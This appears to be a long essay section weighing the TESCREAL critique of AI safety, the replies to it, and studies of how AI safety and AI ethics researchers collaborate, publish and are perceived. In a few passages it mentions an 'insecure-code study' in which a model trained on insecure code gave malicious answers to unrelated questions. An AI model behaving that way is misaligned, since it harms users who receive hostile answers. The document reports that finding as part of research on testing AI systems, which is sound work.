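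Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could transcend itself, and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the other six ideologies have close ties to transhumanism. They also point to overlapping members, shared wealthy backers, and a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists.

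They then explain how people who fear AGI can also want to build it. They compare the bundle to a religion with a heaven and an apocalypse. Its followers believe that AGI that shares our values will end disease and poverty, but that AGI that does not may kill everyone, so the right people must build it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, described doom as the default outcome of AGI with the wrong goals, but still favoured building AGI with the right ones.

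The rest of the argument is about engineering. Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do, but AGI is supposed to do any job, so nobody can design a suitable set of tests for it. Gebru and Torres blame the pursuit of AGI for harm already done, including the use of unchecked training data and pay as low as $1.32 an hour for Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse. They conclude that researchers should instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", such as a program that detects one crop disease or translates one language.

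### Testing the claims

This argument contains four kinds of claim, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Each kind needs different evidence and has different consequences for an experiment such as the insecure-code study.

| Claim | Would it count against a technical result? | What else could it affect? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical descent: the ideologies come from eugenics | No; to think so is the genetic fallacy | How hard people look for old prejudices in new ideas |
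| Shared membership and funding | Not by itself, though it is a reason to want a replication from outside the network | Whether a few donors should set a field's priorities |
| Shared doctrine: the same ideals drive the building of AGI and the fear of it | Only if the doctrine affects what researchers measure or publish | Whose idea of a good future governments should support |
| Effect on research: nobody can properly test a system with no defined job | Yes, if the result is that a general-purpose model is safe | Which systems researchers should build |

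There is good evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics. It includes Huxley's presidency and an Extropian mailing list from 1996, on which leading figures ranked races by intelligence and members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. The connection is weaker for the later ideologies. Effective altruists, for instance, drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's writing about famine. In a later article, *TESCREAL*, Torres adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a second root.

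The fear of uncontrollable machines also has a source outside the TESCREAL bundle. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, though Wang thinks transhumanists shaped AI safety too. In any case, a field's objectionable origins do not invalidate its measurements. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression to statistics, and researchers use both to measure racial bias in AI systems.

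The claims about people and money are easier to check. In Globaia's lists of leading figures, Bostrom appears under four of the seven ideologies and Yudkowsky under three, but 13 of the 18 people appear under only one. The lists are short, and Gebru and Torres also place Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in more than one category. Still, overlap among leaders is a poor guide to overlap among members. Measuring what share of effective altruists want to upload their minds, for example, would take a survey.

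Jaiswal reports the paper's claim that billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. The sums Globaia itemises total about $1.5 billion. Two-thirds of that is the pledge that Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and others made when they founded OpenAI in 2015, and most of the rest is the $500 million that Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic. Some of the links are loose. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

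The early funding supports the claim that people with these beliefs helped to start the companies. It is weaker evidence that the beliefs drive the companies now, because investors can want profits from AI without holding any view about posthuman life. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI by 2023. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry critically, points out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

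The idea that hope for AGI and fear of it go together fits some people well. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded xAI three months later. Altman has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy" within the decade, and his company has warned of human extinction. But the idea does not fit Yudkowsky, who now wants everyone to stop developing AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works toward AGI holds these views.

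They also write that discriminatory attitudes are pervasive in the TESCREAL community. Their evidence includes quotations from key figures and support for Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his claims about race and IQ. They cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal metric that took points off candidates with an IQ of 100. This evidence is a good reason to question the movement's legitimacy, but it cannot show how common the attitudes are. For technical work, a more relevant worry would be that researchers who expect doom choose questions likely to draw malicious answers from a model. Another laboratory can check for that by choosing its own questions.

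The engineering claim matters most for technical work, and it doesn't depend on Huxley's connection to eugenics. One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised for summarising papers and solving maths problems. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got authoritative-sounding nonsense out of it. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody can test one on every task. The insecure-code study, which comes from the field that Gebru and Torres criticise, supports their claim better than Galactica does. Someone who tested the study's model only on programming would have missed its malicious answers to unrelated questions.

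If Gebru and Torres are right about testing, readers should put less trust in safety researchers' reassurances but just as much in their reports of specific failures. One malicious answer proves that a model can give one, but a clean record on a thousand tasks does little to predict how the model will behave on a task nobody tried. Researchers would still have reason to study general systems, because companies have already sold them to the public and somebody has to find out how they fail.

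### The replies

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan objects that the label groups people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI that will not wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who push for delay are responsible for the deaths of sick children whom AI could have helped. Knowing that Gebru and Torres count both men as TESCREALists would not help a senator guess how either would want her to vote.

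Brennan grants that the two men share some unusual assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both want elections and equal laws, and "liberal democracy" is a useful name for what they share. But Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced AI but don't want to become posthuman.

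Torres also considers the bundle dangerous because its thinkers take extreme thought experiments seriously, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain death of many people. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely argue about repugnant cases. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that this is the source of the danger, but adds that they also talk about "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads to atrocities. Their large funders divide money between people alive now and people in the future. Bankman-Fried's fraud is a difficult case for this defence, although Brennan points out that other effective altruists condemned it.

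Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either of them thinks about future generations. This is right when the probability of extinction is high, but at low probabilities the philosophy matters a great deal. A one in 10,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not much more than malaria causes in a year. A person who counts only the living could reasonably put malaria first, while a longtermist who adds trillions of future lives would have to rank AI above it. Brennan would reply that few people rely on such small probabilities, since most of those who worry about AI expect it soon.

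Brennan also turns the charge of extremism against Torres, who has called for people to slow down or completely halt technological innovation. Brennan points out that half of all children used to die before the age of 15, and that disabled people depend on machines to stay alive. This is a serious objection to Torres's politics, but it is irrelevant to whether the TESCREAL bundle exists.

Other critics call the label guilt by association. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains that it lets people attribute the worst of anyone in the supposed bundle to everyone else in it. This complaint is fair against a writer who uses an Extropian's racist email from 1996 to discredit an alignment researcher who was a child at the time, but less fair to the 2024 paper, which says that its claims do not apply to everyone working on AGI. However, people who come across only the acronym will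 not see that qualification.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests how a critic could reject the TESCREAL ideology without rejecting the field of AI safety. It uses the philosophical distinction between a concept and a conception. Almost everyone accepts the concept of justice, for instance, but groups differ in their detailed conceptions of it. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in human history. Critics can propose a better conception and acknowledge good faith where they find it, without condemning the whole agenda as morally impure.

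Gebru and Torres can answer that they are describing the people who set the goals and pay for the work. A label for a network of founders and funders can be accurate even when its members quarrel. Cadbury, Fry and Rowntree were rivals for decades, but Quaker families built much of Britain's chocolate industry, and their religion affected how they ran it. A history of that industry would be incomplete without the Quakers, as a history of AI would be without the transhumanists. But the owners' religion is not evidence of whether a Cadbury chemist measured cocoa butter correctly, and the TESCREAL label is likewise not evidence of whether a technical result in AI safety is correct.

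The network matters more when its members ask people to trust their judgement than when they present experimental results. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) describes a rationalist community that fostered abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this history matters now that its alumni want the public to trust them on AI. A forecast of extinction depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement, so evidence of bad judgement is relevant when assessing it.

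### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Gebru and Torres also think that companies gain from the fear of AGI, because a company that claims to be safeguarding humanity's future can avoid questions about the harm its products do today. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met and decided to sow doubt about the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says the AI industry instead floods the public with warnings about potential future risks.

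The argument became more prominent in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Alexander describes several versions of the suspicion that such warnings are marketing stunts. Some commentators say that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, and others say that companies want to distract people from plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is that the warnings will frighten governments into allowing only a few well-connected companies to build AI.

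Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October, starts from the same puzzle. Josh Marshall, who founded the American political site, found it bizarre that an industry would call its product essential and inevitable while also saying it might exterminate us within two or three years. He looked for an explanation more in people's beliefs than in their profits. He noticed that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it. This is very close to what Gebru and Torres had argued.

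Alexander's reply to the corporate version relies on the survey of mostly academic researchers and on individual careers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

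The 2013 discussion is strong evidence against a marketing plot, but it is also what Gebru and Torres would expect, since the future head of Anthropic was discussing strategy with the founder of LessWrong. The criticism that AI safety fears are marketing is hard to combine with the criticism that they come from ideology. If company leaders got their fears from rationalists, the fears are probably sincere, and if they invented the fears to sell software, the ideology explains very little. A critic who makes both criticisms has to separate motive from effect, because a sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it.

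Alexander's examples concern the motive for talk of extinction, not its effect. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill meant to prevent AI disasters, which is odd if the company hopes fear will bring regulation. But it might have wanted different rules, so its opposition to one bill is weak evidence of its motive. Experimenters have tested another supposed effect of talk of extinction, that it distracts people from present harms.

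### Who took up the term

Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to the announcement of Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, an event with both of them. In June 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) listed the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat among the outlets that had used or investigated the word. For a while Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList", so the label did not much bother at least one of its targets. Brennan thought the concept was beginning to go mainstream, but a writer in Prospect, a British magazine, still assumed that readers "might not have heard" of it.

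The TESCREAL argument has been better received among scholars. First Monday published the 2024 paper in a special issue on AI ideologies and the consolidation of power, which Torres and others discussed on a Tech Policy Press podcast. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the paper, though a reader could accept the recommendation in its title without holding any view on eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) applied the argument to race, contending that the humanity TESCREAL thinkers promise to liberate does not include Black and marginalised people.

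Marshall's articles suggest that the word "TESCREAL" had not spread much further by then. In September 2026, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he shortened the names of the three movements to "ERL". He called their popular versions absurd, but warned that this did not make AI fine. Less than three weeks later he wrote "REL nexus", explaining that he had coined the phrase because he did not know a better one. He had spent a fair amount of time reading about this network by then, so either he had not come across "TESCREAL" or he did not think much of it. He had independently grouped three of the seven movements it stands for, so the argument can evidently spread without the acronym.

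Mentions are a poor measure of persuasion because published texts seldom record whether anyone changed their mind. Brennan uses the word repeatedly to argue against it, and a scholar who cites the paper with approval may have distrusted AI companies for years before reading it.

In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall describes his reaction to a RAND report on existential risk that a friend had recommended. RAND is a think tank with close ties to the American government. He found the report's proposals sensible, especially the idea of ensuring that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them. But when he checked the footnotes, he found that they overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the institutes around them. He complained of a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem" and wrote that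 he could not take these people's word for anything, though he did not know whose word to take instead.

Marshall seems to have relied on a source cue. He discounted the report because of the people behind it, and he had admitted in September that he lacked the background to judge the technical questions himself. But he had also read enough about those people to form a low opinion of their values and reasoning, so he might have reacted the same way if nobody had ever given their movement a name.

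## Studies of the research community: fieldwork, citation maps and surveys of researchers

Josh Marshall distrusted the RAND report because its footnotes kept leading back to the same few people. Two years earlier, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues had described the community around those people in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, April 2024). They studied how ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had grown into a research field.

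### A close community

Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways the community forms and shares its ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. The same people have influenced her reading, her choice of career and her idea of good research.

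Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, paid for organisations, media and research that spread these ideas. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived, and its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, says the team also began studying how alignment researchers work.

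This is good evidence that the community is close-knit, but Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so they can't say whether it is unusually so. Many young fields have their own funders and jargon. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note that hardly anyone has studied the AI ethics community in the same way.

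Critics also call AI safety insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, and much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. A scientist who finds a result on an unfamiliar forum can't assume that a journal's reviewers have checked it, and may judge it by what she has heard about the people who post there. Safety researchers may distrust academia too. A technical researcher interviewed by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, suspected "some prejudice" among safety researchers, who think that much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

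### The definition researchers give and the one they use

Researchers, like outsiders, associate AI safety with a particular outlook. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept researchers believe they are using from the one that determines how they actually apply the term. The first, which they call the "manifest" concept, covers any work to prevent harm from AI. They argue that the second, the "operative" concept, often covers only work on future catastrophes.

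The evidence that researchers use a narrow concept of AI safety comes from texts. Wikipedia's article defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then says it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because powerful, misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. A well-known paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines safety research as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These texts show that prominent researchers use the narrow concept, but not how common it is. To measure that, someone could show a few hundred researchers the same list of abstracts and ask which ones are about AI safety.

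The narrow concept can also affect who gets the label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two papers that report similar experiments on current models, but only one presents its results as a lesson about future systems. Researchers who frame their results this way tend to be those who already think catastrophe is what matters. If so, outsiders who take "AI safety" as a sign of a certain outlook will often be right about the researcher, even when any machine learning laboratory could have run the experiment.

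Harding and Kirk-Giannini would prefer everyone to use the broad definition. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them, so it makes little sense to give one problem to an "ethics" team and the other to a "safety" team. But the broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics. Some ethicists ask whether a company's power over its users is legitimate, or what justice requires for people whom an AI system has already harmed, and neither question is mainly about preventing harm.

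### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in December 2025. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. They also examined collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

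About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are below the overall figure because a collaboration between the camps lowers each camp's share but counts only once in the total. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them would give shares of 100 out of 136 for safety, 77 out of 113 for ethics and 177 out of 213 overall, which almost exactly match the published percentages. The overall share is well above the roughly 50% expected if people chose co-authors without regard to camp.

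However, this calculation does not account for authors who belong to both camps, and the study found that 51% of its 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out of the 83% figure or to have assigned each of them to one side. Using both vocabularies is only weak evidence of working in both fields, but the figure probably makes the divide look sharper than it is.

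Roytburg and Miller also tested how much the connection between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the 100 authors with the most co-authors were removed from the analysis, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83.1% to 85.8%. With 400 removed, it was 90.7%. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile.

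The 58% figure is weak evidence of the divide, though, because the best-connected 1% were still involved in about 53% of the chains when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. Most networks with a few very well-connected members would show a similar concentration. The share of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps is better evidence. It was only 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

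These numbers don't show why the camps are separate. Researchers can work apart without being hostile to each other, just as chemists who study proteins seldom write papers with ecologists who study forests because their subjects differ.

### How papers treat the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found many shared concerns. Researchers in both fields want to understand how models reach their outputs, doubt that benchmarks measure what they should, worry about weak governance, and study how to build human values into AI.

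Ethics and safety researchers often approach the same problems differently. An ethics researcher might ask whether someone refused a loan by an algorithm gets an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher might trace the same kind of model's internal computations to monitor or control it. Other topics belong almost entirely to one side. Facial recognition and racial disparity appeared only in the ethics papers, and self-improving AI agents were mostly a safety concern.

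Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then sorted the papers by how they handled the divide.

| Way of handling the divide | What it looks like in a paper | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field, or mentions it without much discussion | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Places the two fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements | 1.4% | 2.7% |
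| Critical bridging | Takes the disagreements seriously and looks for shared problems | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit the other side or rejects its way of framing the problem | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Only 32 papers were confrontational, 26 of them from ethics. Some argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Others argued, as Gebru and Torres do, that talk of extinction hides present harms. A safety researcher could answer both arguments, so even the most hostile category includes ordinary criticism.

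The large share of disengaged papers is not evidence of hostility either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but they could measure only whether a paper discussed it. Someone who writes about making image recognition more reliable may have no reason to mention it.

The counts for the rarer categories are also uncertain. A language model sorted the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers it had first put in a rare category but only 100 of the roughly 3,370 it had called disengaged. If the model misclassified just 2% of the disengaged papers, that would be nearly 70 papers, more than twice the number of confrontational ones. The two researchers initially agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is less reassuring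 than an independent check would be.

The confrontational papers rarely dealt with technical results. About a third discussed moral reasoning, and a similar share discussed reward modelling, in which researchers train a system on what people prefer. None addressed robustness against attacks, a common subject of technical safety research. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another model to record the positions in the three rare categories, only 1.4% rejected a risk or a proposed remedy, while 26% accepted one with conditions. The critics mostly seem to dispute whose values AI should follow and which problems deserve attention, which challenges AI safety's legitimacy more than its credibility.

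Published papers are a poor place to look for insults, since reviewers and editors tend to remove them. The study did not cover social media or LessWrong, where people can be ruder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the stereotypes that safety researchers all believe in strong longtermism and that ethics researchers are "AI capability deniers", and think these persist partly because the fields avoid talking about their disagreements.

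### Practical barriers

Asking researchers about their work can reveal obstacles that don't show up in their papers. In August 2026, Bo and colleagues published a study based on a survey of 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviews with 17 of them. They mainly wanted to know why the field so rarely studies people, for example through interviews or trials, but some of the answers concern the divide between safety and ethics. Interviewees thought the two communities had similar goals but different methods. One said it was hard to find experts in human-centred AI even when people wanted to work with them. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least often.

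The survey also asked about four possible harms, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, governance and social researchers largely agreed about how serious each one was, although governance researchers expected the harms sooner. This agreement is surprising if beliefs about extinction are what divide the field.

Lack of time and money seems to be a bigger barrier to research with human subjects than concern about reputation. On a scale from 0 to 4, the respondents rated lack of time as a barrier at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, and harm to their careers at 0.9. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Costs like these would keep some technical researchers from using the methods of AI ethics even if labels like "doomer" didn't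 exist.

Reputation still mattered a great deal to some researchers. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman, doing "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose adviser cared about benchmarks and AGI planned to slip in the social questions the student thought important, while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. In both cases the stigma attached to a method and had little to do with ideology, but it led the researchers to avoid or disguise work they thought was valuable, much as ideological labels might.

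Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together. People who refuse to engage with the other side probably don't attend, so the survey likely underestimates hostility. Even at this conference, one interviewee felt that safety dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". The survey had no questions about respondents' political views.

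### How worried are AI researchers?

Both camps claim to speak for AI researchers, most of whom belong to neither. Scott Alexander defends AI safety using the AI Impacts surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and half of those asked about the risk gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only 3.4% of answers to its main open question mentioned existential risk.

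These results can both be true because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked for the probability of a particular outcome, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher who thinks that extinction has a 5% chance and that a flood of fake news is nearly certain could answer "5%" to the first and "fake news" to the second. Suppose 100 researchers answered both surveys, 50 gave extinction a probability of at least 5%, and three named it as their main worry. Then at least 47 gave extinction that probability but named something else as their main worry.

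The 3.4% is also less striking beside the other answers, since even the most common worry, deliberate misuse by criminals and others, accounted for only 10.6%. Careless or inappropriate use followed at 9.9%, and misinformation at 8.8%. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and had further categories for advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several. A minority of responses therefore raised concerns associated with AI safety, while nearly 25% mentioned worries about how people use AI, such as misuse and blind trust.

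Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness, because it brings extinction to the attention of people who may never have thought about it and requires them to give a number. A 5% chance of extinction would be alarming in any other technology, so it is odd that people who believe the risk is that high would worry more about fake news. Some respondents may have picked a small round number to say that they could not rule extinction out. Others may worry most about problems they expect soon or feel able to do something about.

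Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that the AI Impacts questions assumed a doomer's perspective. Respondents could reject the idea that AI was dangerous by answering zero, but repeated questions about catastrophe still imply that it is reasonable to expect one. If researchers who dislike such questions decline to answer them, the remaining respondents will also be more worried than average.

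O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that asking for predictions hides researchers' uncertainty and prevents them from raising other concerns. They also mention that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. That is a reason to check its wording, but their own survey needs checking too. Their team wanted to broaden a debate that they thought a few powerful voices dominated, and they present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's priorities. That figure is low because their survey asked for only one worry.

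The samples also differed. AI Impacts recruited people who had contributed to major conferences and journals. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors from an online preprint archive, including some in other fields who used or studied AI, and only 7.6% responded. To measure how much of the gap comes from the questions, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions in random order.

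Neither survey supports dividing researchers into doomers and everyone else. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87% thought that the benefits at least balanced the risks. Researchers' main worries did vary with their views about AGI. Among those who considered it inevitable, 5% named extinction or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who didn't. Researchers may therefore choose different problems because they disagree about whether to expect AGI, even if they don't care about labels.

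### Telling labels from other causes

To show that labels keep safety and ethics researchers apart, a study would have to compare people with similar methods and interests. Editors could send reviewers from both fields the same paper, with acknowledgements that name as funder either Coefficient Giving, which is linked to EA, or a national science agency. If reviewers rated the experiment as less sound when the paper named the EA-linked funder, the label would have reduced the paper's credibility. If they rated it as equally sound but were less willing to work with the paper's authors, the label would have reduced the authors' legitimacy.

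Researchers could also use Roytburg and Miller's data to match each pair of authors from different camps with a pair from the same camp whose papers are equally similar in topic and method. If the pairs from different camps still wrote together less often, subject matter would not explain the difference, although geography and funding might.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers another test, because it suddenly made "effective altruist" a more damaging label without changing anyone's research methods. A researcher could compare technical authors who had taken EA-linked grants with similar authors who had not, and count how often each group co-wrote papers with ethics researchers before and after the collapse. If the label mattered, the first group's collaborations should have fallen relative to the second's. The comparison should exclude authors who lost their funding when FTX failed,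 since they might have stopped collaborating for lack of money. Papers take time to write and publish, so much of any effect would appear only in 2023 and 2024.

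## Controlled experiments on names, messengers and accusations

No published experiment appears to have tested how calling a researcher a "doomer" or an "effective altruist" affects belief in their technical findings. But experimenters have measured how much people like some of the names used in the AI debate, and how belief in a message changes when it comes from a different source or when someone accuses its author of something.

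### How much people like the names

The closest test so far is a set of three pilot studies by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, on names used in and around effective altruism. It had finished its initial studies by 23 August 2024, according to the project's Manifund fundraising page, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*. Rethink Priorities has ties to the movement whose name it was testing, since Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work and the Centre for Effective Altruism is a past client, but the results were unfavourable to the movement.

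In the first study, about 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and said how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each. Participants randomly saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of a cause, so about 700 people saw each version. For AI risk, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that could cause human extinction.

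People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The difference was large for some causes, such as factory farming, but absent for climate change and pandemics. The pandemic result is surprising because the controversial description mentioned the destruction of humanity. Talk of extinction evidently doesn't always put people off, although Rethink Priorities suspects that COVID-19 had made it sound less alarmist when the subject was disease. Only the moderate AI description mentioned regulation, so the two AI descriptions differed in more than whether they mentioned extinction.

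The second study separated names from descriptions. Of about 2,100 American adults, 690 saw only names, such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", 696 saw only descriptions, and 710 saw both. Most names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers, presumably not knowing what the words meant. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. Even people who saw only its description liked it less than the other ideas, so a better name alone would probably not solve the problem.

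In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00 and global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, and pandemic preparedness scored about the same. Effective giving averaged 5.65, and effective altruism scored similarly. Longtermism averaged much lower, at 4.75, but was still on the favourable side of the midpoint. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 61% would rate it above effective giving.

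In Britain, effective altruism was only slightly less popular than AI safety in 2024, nearly two years after FTX collapsed and two years before Trump administration officials attacked the movement. Traders on the prediction market Manifold got four of six questions about the studies wrong, and wrongly expected the British to prefer effective altruism to catastrophic risk reduction.

Rethink Priorities cautioned against reading much into the pilots. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, and different descriptions might have produced different results. Each person also rated several items, which encourages comparison, whereas people usually come across one name at a time. In 2025 the team found that messages containing "doing good better" did worse than those without it, and a second study confirmed this. But in its latest update on Manifund, the team was still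 designing studies to compare AI with effective altruism more generally, so the 2024 comparison has not yet been replicated.

### Labels that hardly changed belief

All three pilots measured liking. Michael Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) instead tested whether a label changes belief, using "conspiracy theory", which has a much worse reputation than "effective altruism". In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely 20 claims were to be true. Fifteen were speculative, and five described real events, such as the American government's mind-control experiments. The questions called the claims either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 out of 5 under both names. The real conspiracies scored slightly higher when called "conspiracy theories", but the difference could easily be chance.

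People may already have had opinions about those claims, so Wood invented a scandal for his second experiment. He showed 802 Americans a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money for its election campaign. The headline referred to either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". Participants rated how likely, plausible and convincing the accusations were, among other things. The average rating was 4.81 out of 7 for the "conspiracy theories" headline and 4.89 for the "corruption allegations" headline.

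Psychologists usually report such a difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Wood's *d* was 0.07, which was not statistically significant, but the margin of error extended to about 0.2, so the label may have had a small effect that he missed.

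Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated Wood's first experiment with 170 people and again found almost no effect. At the end, they asked participants which term the questions had used. Forty-two people who had read about "ideas" thought they had read about "conspiracy theories", while one person made the opposite mistake. People apparently supply the label themselves when a claim sounds like a conspiracy theory. This does not fully explain the result, because the label still had no effect after they excluded everyone who had misremembered the term.

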